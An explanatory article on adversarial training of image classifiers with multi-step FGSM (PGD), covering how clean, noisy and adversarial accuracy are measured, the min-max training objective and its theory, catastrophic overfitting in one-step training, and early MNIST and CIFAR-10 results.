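# Training on multi-step FGSM adversarial examples, and its cost in accuracy on clean images

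## Clean, noisy and adversarial test images, and what is meant by a gap

Adversarial training is a way to make an image classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each picture in whatever way most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier learns to give the altered picture its correct label. The usual algorithm makes the alteration in several small steps and is called multi-step FGSM (fast gradient sign method) or PGD (projected gradient descent). Interest in the method dates from the mid-2010s, after researchers showed that neural networks that label photographs very accurately mislabel altered copies that a person can hardly tell from the originals. Adversarial training has held up better than most proposed defences, many of which failed against more careful attacks.

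A network trained on multi-step FGSM adversarial examples usually labels clean, unaltered photographs less accurately than a network trained without them, but it often copes better with images that are noisy but not adversarial. People often summarize these two effects by saying that adversarial training brings a network closer to noisy test images and takes it further from clean ones. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "closer" and "further" mean, because the literature uses the word "gap" for at least three different quantities.

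### The classifier, its loss and the size of a change

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness for each pixel, which makes 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "ship". The label with the highest score is its answer. A neural network classifier has many adjustable constants, called weights. ResNet-18, a small standard network used in many of the experiments, has about 11 million.

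Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. The network's scores are turned into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one number changes. Ordinary training computes the slopes for the weights and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes for the input's 3,072 brightness values. A positive slope means that brightening that value a little raises the loss. Changing one value slightly has almost no effect, but the effects add up when thousands of values each change in the direction that raises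 the loss.

Without some limit, the attacker could replace the image with a different one, so researchers fix a budget, ε, and measure the change with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance in 3,072 dimensions. By convention, researchers first divide the brightness values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why budgets are often written as fractions such as 8/255. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may set a pixel's red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, about 3% of the full range either way, and may change every other value in the image by as much. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, also common for small images, the attacker could change a single value by 127 steps or every value by about 2.3.

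### Three kinds of test image

Researchers test classifiers on images that were not used in training, often from one of four datasets. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 classes, and CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. ImageNet, the largest, has photographs of ordinary size in 1,000 classes. Classification gets much harder as the number of classes grows. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026), an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 correctly labels 95.09% of the test images in CIFAR-10, 75.42% in CIFAR-100 and 60.40% in Tiny-ImageNet. Unaltered images like these make up the clean domain, where a domain is a distribution from which images are drawn.

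The standard benchmark for corrupted images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, in four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital faults such as low contrast, pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. Each kind comes at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the whole set. CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C do the same with smaller images. Some later papers, such as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), count 19 corruptions because they include four extra ones meant for tuning. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that nobody train on the corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test a network on corruptions it has not seen.

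Corruptions at severity 1 can be barely visible, while those at severity 5 often hide the object altogether, so *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5. An early draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warns that results on 32-by-32 images do not predict results on larger ones, which matters here because much of the work on adversarial training uses CIFAR-10, whose images are that size. File compression can also change which network scores higher. The ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared them with the same corruptions applied in memory, without compression. At the mildest contrast setting, an ordinary network scored 68.2% in memory against 66.5% for a noise-trained one, but 62.5% against 63.9% on the compressed files.

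The remaining domain is adversarial images. Given an image that the network labels correctly, an adversarial version is any valid image within the budget that the same network labels wrongly. An attacker therefore computes new adversarial images from each network's weights, whereas ImageNet-C is a fixed set of files used to test every network. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the contrast as average case against worst case. Corruption tests average over corruptions that don't depend on the classifier, while adversarial tests search for the single most harmful change.

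Adversarial changes reduce accuracy much more than random noise of the same size. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a ResNet-18 with 94.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell to 92.7% when random noise of magnitude 8/255 was added to the images, and to 86.6% at 16/255. Accuracy was zero with adversarial changes of either size.

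### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack, and it means little unless reported with the attack and its budget, the limit on how much each image may be changed. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the images that no change within the budget could make the network mislabel. In practice, researchers can only report that a particular attack failed to find such a change, so a weak attack overstates robust accuracy.

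Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute much of the overestimation of robustness to attacks that use a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the search gets stuck at a mediocre point however many steps it takes. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient becomes so small when a network gives the correct label a probability extremely close to 1 that the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust because it is very confident.

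Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a new loss that does not change when the network's scores all grow by the same factor. The third, FAB, is a gradient-based attack of a different design. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only the network's outputs from up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robustly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in nearly every case, by more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

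The choice of test can reverse a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained one network on clean and adversarial images together and attacked it at 8/255. Its accuracy was 49.75% against ten steps of PGD, which would pass for a good result, but only 7.03% against AutoAttack. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on the true accuracy under attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists the lowest known accuracy alongside the AutoAttack result.

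### Three meanings of "gap"

The claim about clean images draws heavily on *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), in which EfficientNet-B3, an ImageNet network, reached 81.7% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 78.2% after training on adversarial images alone. The paper attributed the loss to "distribution mismatch", meaning that adversarial and clean images come from different domains and what a network learns on one does not carry over well to the other. It offered this as a hypothesis, but *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) states it as fact. The claim about noisy images draws on the argument in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors under noise and errors under attack are manifestations of the same phenomenon. If so, training against attacks should also help with noise.

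Taken literally, the distribution gap is the distance between the distribution of images a network trains on and the distribution of images it is tested on. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes ordinary data augmentation as a way of narrowing this distance. If every training image is adversarial, the training distribution has moved away from the clean one more or less by construction, but how far it has moved and whether the move is what lowers accuracy on clean images remain open questions. The distance is also hard to measure. As *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) observes, the attacks depend on the current weights, so the training distribution shifts with every epoch (one pass through the training images).

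A distance also doesn't translate directly into errors. Zhang and colleagues used statistics from inside an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 to estimate how far adversarial and noisy images each lie from clean ones. At a perturbation size of 16/255, they found no significant difference between the two distances, but accuracy was 86.6% on the noisy images and zero on the adversarial ones. They didn't compare adversarial images with noisy ones directly, and that distance is needed to support the part of the claim about noisy images.

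Many papers instead use "gap" to mean one network's drop in accuracy from clean images to noisy ones. This drop is easy to measure but can be misleading, since it can shrink only because accuracy on clean images fell. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Network (invented figures) | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 76% | 19 points |
| Adversarial training, worse on noise | 85% | 68% | 17 points |
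| Adversarial training, unchanged on noise | 85% | 76% | 9 points |
| Adversarial training, better on noise | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

All three adversarially trained networks have a smaller drop than the ordinary one, but only the last labels noisy images more accurately. The network with 68% is worse on both tests and still shows a "narrower gap", because it starts from a lower clean accuracy and keeps four fifths of it, the same proportion as the ordinary network. This is plausible in practice, since *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that the ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to clean ImageNet accuracy was roughly constant across its ordinary and adversarially trained models. When the ratio is constant, any loss of clean accuracy shrinks the drop.

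The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy can also grow when a network improves on both kinds of image. Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network's errors on corrupted images as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, a network from 2012, and score the rise in errors from clean to corrupted images in the same way. ResNet-50, a later network, gets 76.7% on the first measure and 105.0% on the second. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more because it starts from a much higher accuracy on clean ones.

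Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, treat clean accuracy as a confounder and correct for it. They fit a curve, β, to the results of ordinary networks to predict accuracy on a harder test set from accuracy on the standard one. A network's effective robustness is then ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁), where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard set and acc₂ its accuracy on the harder one. A positive ρ alone does not make a network useful, since an intervention such as adversarial training may have lowered both accuracies. They therefore also measure relative robustness, τ, which is the network's accuracy on the harder set minus that of the same network without the intervention. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points more accurate than their clean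 accuracy predicted (ρ = +6.7), but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same networks without adversarial training (τ = −8.5).

The remaining meaning of "gap" is a difference between two networks on the same test images, and relative robustness is one example. On clean images this difference is the clean cost, the ordinary network's accuracy minus the adversarially trained one's. (Bunzel (2026) subtracts in the opposite order in *VanillaBench*, so losses there are negative.) The ResNet-18 that Hou and Liu adversarially trained at 8/255 scores 84.07% on clean CIFAR-10, against 95.09% for the ordinarily trained one, a clean cost of 11.02 points. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained network scores 43.10% and the ordinary one 0.00%. Which network is more accurate depends on the test domain, and within the corrupted domain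 it can depend on the corruption. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget beat ordinary training on every corruption type, but in the 2019 work on test error in noise, the adversarially trained network was well behind the ordinary one on fog and contrast in CIFAR-10-C.

Applied to pairs of networks, the claim implies that adversarial training raises accuracy on noisy images and lowers it on clean images. Experiments can check both predictions. Controlled training runs and comparisons of published models provide evidence about clean accuracy, as does theoretical work on when a loss is unavoidable. Tests on corrupted images provide evidence about noisy accuracy, provided that they report accuracies and not only drops in accuracy. Measurements inside networks provide direct evidence about the distribution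 gap. Altered training schemes test its role indirectly, since a scheme that corrects for the gap should recover clean accuracy if the gap causes the loss.

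## How multi-step FGSM training works

Adversarial training generates new altered images for every batch by searching against the current network. The quality of the search affects clean accuracy as well as robustness, because a poor search can return images that are easier to classify than the originals. Multi-step FGSM builds on a one-step search from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which derives the search from a linear approximation of the loss.

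### One step along the sign of the gradient

Write x for an image's list of values, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights and L(θ, x, y) for the loss. If an attacker adds a small change δ to the image, the new loss is approximately

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and g·δ is the sum of each slope times the change in that value. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to ε regardless of what happens to the others, so the attacker can maximize each term of the sum separately. The best choice is to add ε where the slope is positive and subtract ε where it is negative, however steep or shallow the slope. This gives the fast gradient sign method,

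x_adv = x + ε·sign(g),

and a predicted rise in loss of ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes.

For a linear classifier, one such step finds the worst change exactly. Suppose there are two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and the classifier answers with the sign of the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input value. The slopes of the score are then the weights themselves, whatever the image. A change within the budget can shift the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The usual loss for such a classifier is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which always rises as the score moves towards the wrong side, so the worst-case loss is

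log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from the margin on every image. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the effect of this penalty can fade once the classifier gets the training images right by a wide margin, but that it worsens underfitting in a classifier that already underfits them.

The handicap can be large because it grows with the number of input values. For example, an invented linear classifier for 32-by-32 colour images has 3,072 weights, all of size 0.01. At a budget of 8/255, the worst change shifts its score by 0.96. Random changes of the same size, up or down with equal chance, mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.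 Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason. Most networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone, so the network is linear within each of many small regions of input space. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of these regions, and that FGSM directions tend to cross more of them than random directions do. The success of FGSM attacks shows that the linear approximation is often good enough to fool an ordinary network, but it doesn't reliably find the worst change.

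### Several small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new point and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, call this the basic iterative method:

x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ).

Here α is the step size, smaller than ε, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If a pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, clipping moves it back to a difference of exactly ε. Clipping also keeps every value within the valid brightness range, so a pixel already at full white can only get darker.

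An invented example with two input values shows what the extra gradients are good for. Let u and v be the changes to the two values, and let the loss change by u + 0.5v − 20uv. The budget is ε = 0.1, the step size is α = 0.04, and the search starts from the unaltered image at (0, 0). The slopes are 1 − 20v in the u direction and 0.5 − 20u in the v direction. Both are positive at the start, so FGSM goes straight to (0.1, 0.1). The linear approximation predicts a rise in loss of 0.15, but the loss actually falls by 0.05, because the −20uv term outweighs the other two. The small steps turn instead:

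| Step | Position (u, v) | Signs of the slopes there | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | +, + | 0 |
| 1 | (0.04, 0.04) | +, − | 0.028 |
| 2 | (0.08, 0) | +, − | 0.08 |
| 3 | (0.1, −0.04) | +, − | 0.16 |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.08) | +, − | 0.22 |
| 5 | (0.1, −0.1) | +, − | 0.25 |

After one step, the slope of the loss in v has changed sign, so the following steps move v in the opposite direction. Clipping stops u at 0.1 on step 3 and v at −0.1 on step 5. At that point, the loss has risen by 0.25, the maximum within the budget.

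The small steps don't always reach the highest loss within the budget. A search that starts at (−0.08, 0.08) ends at (−0.1, 0.1), where the loss has risen by only 0.15 and both slopes point beyond the edge of the budget. Real networks have many such local maxima. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore begin each search from a random point within the budget, so an image gets a different starting point each time it comes up in training. To see how much the starting point matters, they ran the search from 100,000 random starts on each of a few images. The maxima they found were about as far apart as randomly chosen points but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein's later finding that a fixed step size can leave the search stuck counts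 against the conjecture, at least for the standard settings.

Cevher (2023), in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, calls the name PGD (projected gradient descent) a misnomer because the search climbs the loss, and notes that practitioners mostly use the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient itself. Each sign step moves every pixel value by exactly α unless the value is clipped, which makes the step size easier to choose. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The steps add up to 14/255, nearly the full width of the range from −8/255 to 8/255. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1/255 on ImageNet and set the number of steps according to the budget, which gives ten steps at 8/255.

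### The min-max objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues state the goal of adversarial training as a single problem,

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network on what the attack finds. In practice an algorithm alternates between them:

1. Draw a batch of labelled training images and apply the usual random crops and flips.
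2. For each image, pick a random point within the budget and take k sign steps from it, with the weights held fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a little way against that gradient, discard the altered images and start again with a new batch.

Pure adversarial training uses only adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues instead used a mixed loss, giving equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version. Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions and gave those a weight of 0.3 in the loss. The mixing ratio has a large effect on clean accuracy.

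The pure version still takes clean images into account indirectly. An unaltered image is within its own budget (δ = 0), so the worst-case loss on an image is never lower than the clean loss. A network with a worst-case loss near zero on its training images therefore classifies the clean originals correctly too. Accuracy on clean training images can fall only if the network fails to get the worst-case loss that low, while accuracy on clean test images can also fall because the network generalizes less well. This reasoning assumes that the search finds the true maximum. A poor search can return an image with a lower loss than the original, as FGSM did in the example above.

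Step 3 of the loop takes some justifying. The quantity to minimize is φ(θ) = max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y), and the worst δ depends on the weights. When the weights change, the loss at the old worst δ changes, and the worst δ also moves. The algorithm accounts for the change in loss and ignores the movement of δ. A result from the 1960s, Danskin's theorem, makes this legitimate under certain conditions. If the allowed changes form a closed and bounded set, the loss has a gradient with respect to the weights that varies continuously, and there is exactly one worst change δ*, then

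∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

Because δ* maximizes the loss, no small allowed move away from it raises the loss to first order. A small shift in δ* therefore contributes nothing to the slope of φ.

In practice, training does not meet these conditions. With ReLU units, the loss has no gradient at some points, though Mądry and colleagues reply that training has essentially no chance of landing exactly on one. The search also finds only an approximate local maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes. Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region around it, so a step in the weights still lowers the worst-case loss in that region. However, the loss could rise elsewhere in the perturbation budget.

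Several changes to an image may also be tied for the worst. Mądry and colleagues claimed that stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher gives a simple counterexample. Let the loss be θδ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0.5 the only worst change is δ = 1, and the theorem correctly gives a slope of 1. At θ = 0 every δ is equally bad. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so the algorithm lowers θ below zero and |θ| goes up. Mądry and colleagues had proved that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. That inference holds where the worst-case loss is smooth, but |θ| has a sharp corner at θ = 0 and rises in both directions.

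Latorre and colleagues developed a training method that accounts for several adversarial perturbations at once. On CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster early in training, but ordinary PGD training still gave better results for networks with ReLU units and batch normalization (a layer that rescales values using the averages of the current batch). They say that current theory cannot explain why. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial training loss decline steadily in their experiments. Results like these support PGD training more than the theorem does.

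Some researchers object to the min-max formulation itself, which makes training a zero-sum game between network and attacker. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that alternating best responses may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model where the game has a unique equilibrium and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace some of the method's failures to the use of a surrogate loss in place of the error rate. In an example from Cevher's lectures, the correct label is "dog" and an attack can produce two altered images. The first gets probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, while the second gets 0.26 for dog and at most 0.25 for each of three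 other classes. The network mislabels only the first image, but the cross-entropy loss is 0.71 for the first and 1.35 for the second, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects the image that the network still labels correctly.

Multi-step training takes much more compute than ordinary training because each step of the search needs a forward pass to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient, as much as a whole ordinary update. With k steps, each update therefore takes about k + 1 times as much compute. That is twice as much for FGSM, eight times for the seven steps used on CIFAR-10, and 41 times for the 40 steps used on MNIST. This is why researchers have kept returning to one-step training despite its problems.

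### Augmentation, and the worst distribution near the data

The training loop closely resembles data augmentation, except that adversarial changes, unlike crops and flips, depend on the network's current weights. The algorithm makes new examples at every update because a network can learn to classify a fixed set of altered images and remain vulnerable to new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues also note that people usually augment data with changes they expect in the test set, such as small shifts of the object, whereas adversarial changes are unlikely to occur naturally and are useful because they expose the network's mistakes.

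They also describe the method as a search for hard examples among all the noisy versions of an image. Training on randomly chosen noisy versions should then be a much less efficient way to protect the network, and they tested this on MNIST. An ordinary network mislabelled 89.4% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. The error rate was 86.2% after training with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε, 90.4% after training with uniform noise between −ε and ε, and 17.9% after training on FGSM images.

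In principle, protection against adversarial examples carries over to random noise within the same budget. The average loss over such noise cannot exceed the worst loss within the budget, so a network with a low worst-case loss also has a low average loss on images with that much noise. This is the simplest theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to help with noisy images. The argument does not cover fog, low contrast or heavy noise, which change many pixels by far more than 8/255.

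Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the link to shifted distributions exact. They start from the distribution of the clean data, P₀, and train for the worst distribution within a distance ρ of it:

min over θ of [ max over distributions P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[L] ].

W is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving its images, where the cost increases with how far an image moves. Searching over all distributions seems impractical, so Sinha and colleagues replace the limit ρ with a penalty γ on the cost of moving. The problem then becomes finding, separately for each image x, the z that maximizes L(θ, z, y) − γ·c(z, x), where c(z, x) is the cost of moving x to z. A high penalty keeps the changes small. Moving every image to its own worst z produces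 the worst distribution. Steps 1 to 4 of multi-step FGSM do the same under a different limit, which allows each image the same maximum change. A limit on the average cost would let an attacker make larger changes to images that are easy to push over a class boundary and leave the rest alone. Under either limit, the "distribution mismatch" with clean images is built into the objective.

In the penalty version, if the loss is smooth in the input and the penalty is high enough, the inner problem has a single maximum that gradient steps reach quickly, and the formula from Danskin's theorem holds. Sinha and colleagues prove that training then converges to a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss is zero, as fast as ordinary training does on comparable problems. In their implementation, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The guarantee covers only small changes and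 smooth networks. They also prove that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to images that differ from the training data without being adversarial. It treats the worst distribution as a fictitious new domain and trains on it to improve performance on real domains the network has never seen. The method measures distance between the network's internal representations of two images rather than their pixels, so a colour version of a greyscale picture can count as nearby. Each round of training adds the new images to the dataset and keeps the originals. The resulting networks did better on unseen domains in digit recognition and in scene labelling across seasons and weather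 conditions. This is some evidence that hard examples near the data can help with non-adversarial shifts. It applies only loosely to multi-step FGSM, which changes each pixel by at most a few brightness levels and, in its pure form, drops the clean images.

### Why one step is not enough

Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, even though the attack is meant to make classification harder. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes to an image, and a single step produces a simple, predictable pattern of pluses and minuses. A network can learn to infer the label from this pattern. Under the strict definition, an image's label has leaked if the network correctly classifies a version altered using the correct label but misclassifies one altered without it. Kurakin and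 colleagues also tested the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to have attracted attention. The effect disappears with multi-step attacks, presumably because their output is harder to predict.

One-step training still gives little protection against multi-step attacks when the training attack does not use the correct label. In their main ImageNet experiments, Kurakin and colleagues used a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the class the network rates least likely, which does not require the correct label. At a budget of 8/255, training raised accuracy under this attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, but under a multi-step version of the attack it raised accuracy only from 1.8% to 3.0%.

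In the worked example, FGSM landed on a point where the loss was lower than at the start, which suggests how this can happen. Training favors a loss that curves this way because the curvature lowers the loss on the training images, even though it doesn't make the network robust. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) summarizes a similar finding by Tramèr and colleagues that, in one-step training, a network can settle on a degenerate solution in which its gradients lead only to easy adversarial examples.

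Wong, Rice and Kolter revived one-step training in 2020 by adding a random start. They found that accuracy under PGD could drop to almost nothing within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rose sharply, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robustness to PGD collapsed around epoch 22, returned at about epoch 45 and disappeared permanently after epoch 72. During a collapse, the network misclassified many images at points partway along the FGSM step, even though it classified them correctly at both ends. Multi-step attacks find these mistakes because they stop at points in between, while FGSM misses them because it always takes the full step. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the step's fixed length, not its direction. In the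 same experiment, training with just two PGD steps produced none of these mistakes.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe the same pattern as overfitting to ε. They trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of other lengths. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. Random starts reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found that FGSM with a random start still collapsed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 6/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. To prevent this, they add stronger noise to the image, up to twice ε, and don't clip the result back. Teymourian and colleagues instead vary the step length according to how curved the loss is. Both methods prevented the collapse in the papers' tests, but Teymourian and colleagues concede that nobody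 yet fully understands its cause.

Catastrophic overfitting also makes the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training harder to measure. According to Teymourian and colleagues, the overfitting does not reduce clean accuracy. If so, an affected network could be mistaken for a robust one with a small loss of clean accuracy until someone ran a multi-step attack. In Cevher's lectures, however, an FGSM-trained network for CIFAR-10 did lose clean accuracy. At its best checkpoint, it had 81.96% clean accuracy and 42.64% accuracy under ten-step PGD. By the end of training, these had fallen to 75.43% and 1.49%, while its accuracy under FGSM was 94.22%.

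### Early results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In the first experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with equal weight on clean and FGSM images, and its error rate on clean test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had an error rate of 1.14%, but with adversarial training it averaged 0.782% over five runs. This was the lowest error rate reported until then for networks that don't use information about which pixels are neighbours, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%. When the network mislabelled an FGSM image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

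Two years later, the one-step training of Kurakin and colleagues lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggest that adversarial training acts as a regularizer, which keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. That helps on a small dataset where overfitting is the main problem, but it hurts on ImageNet, where networks of the time had trouble fitting the training images at all. This explanation fits the linear case, in which adversarial training makes underfitting worse. When they tried multi-step examples in training, they got no robustness and could not prevent a significant loss of clean accuracy, and they wondered whether much larger networks were necessary.

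Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work the next year, on smaller images. Their MNIST network scored 98.8% on clean images, against 99.2% after ordinary training, and kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts with ε = 0.3. The simplicity of MNIST images may have helped. Their pixels are nearly all black or white, and training had reduced the network's first layer to three brightness thresholds, which remove small changes to dark pixels.

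CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut. Mądry and colleagues trained a simple residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide, and attacked both at 8/255:

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
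| Wide, FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM images lost about five points of clean accuracy and gained no robustness to PGD. Their accuracy was higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, which is characteristic of label leaking. Training on PGD images did produce robustness, but it lowered clean accuracy more, by 13.3 points for the simple network and 7.9 for the wide one. Width therefore made much more difference to clean accuracy than to robust accuracy, where the wide network was only 2.1 points ahead.

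Mądry and colleagues explain geometrically why adversarial training can need a larger network. Ordinary training has to separate the data points, while adversarial training has to separate the boxes of side 2ε around them, which can take a much more complicated boundary. On MNIST, they started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits when trained on clean images, but when trained on PGD images they gave the same answer for every digit.

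## Theory: when robustness must cost clean accuracy

Theorists have asked whether robustness would still reduce clean accuracy however large the network and its training set were. They study invented data distributions that are simple enough to analyze exactly. In some of these, no classifier can be both accurate and robust, while in others such a classifier exists but a learner with a limited number of examples fails to find it.

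### Weak features that an attack can reverse

The best-known argument that the loss is unavoidable comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their model, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and d + 1 input values, or features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise,

x₂, …, x_{d+1} each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

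The first feature is usually right. The others are weak, because η is small compared with the noise.

Take p = 0.95 and 10,000 weak features with η = 0.031. The sign of one weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Their average is much more reliable, because most of the noise cancels out. It has a mean of 0.031y and a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01, so its sign is right with probability Φ(3.1), or 99.9%. (Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.)

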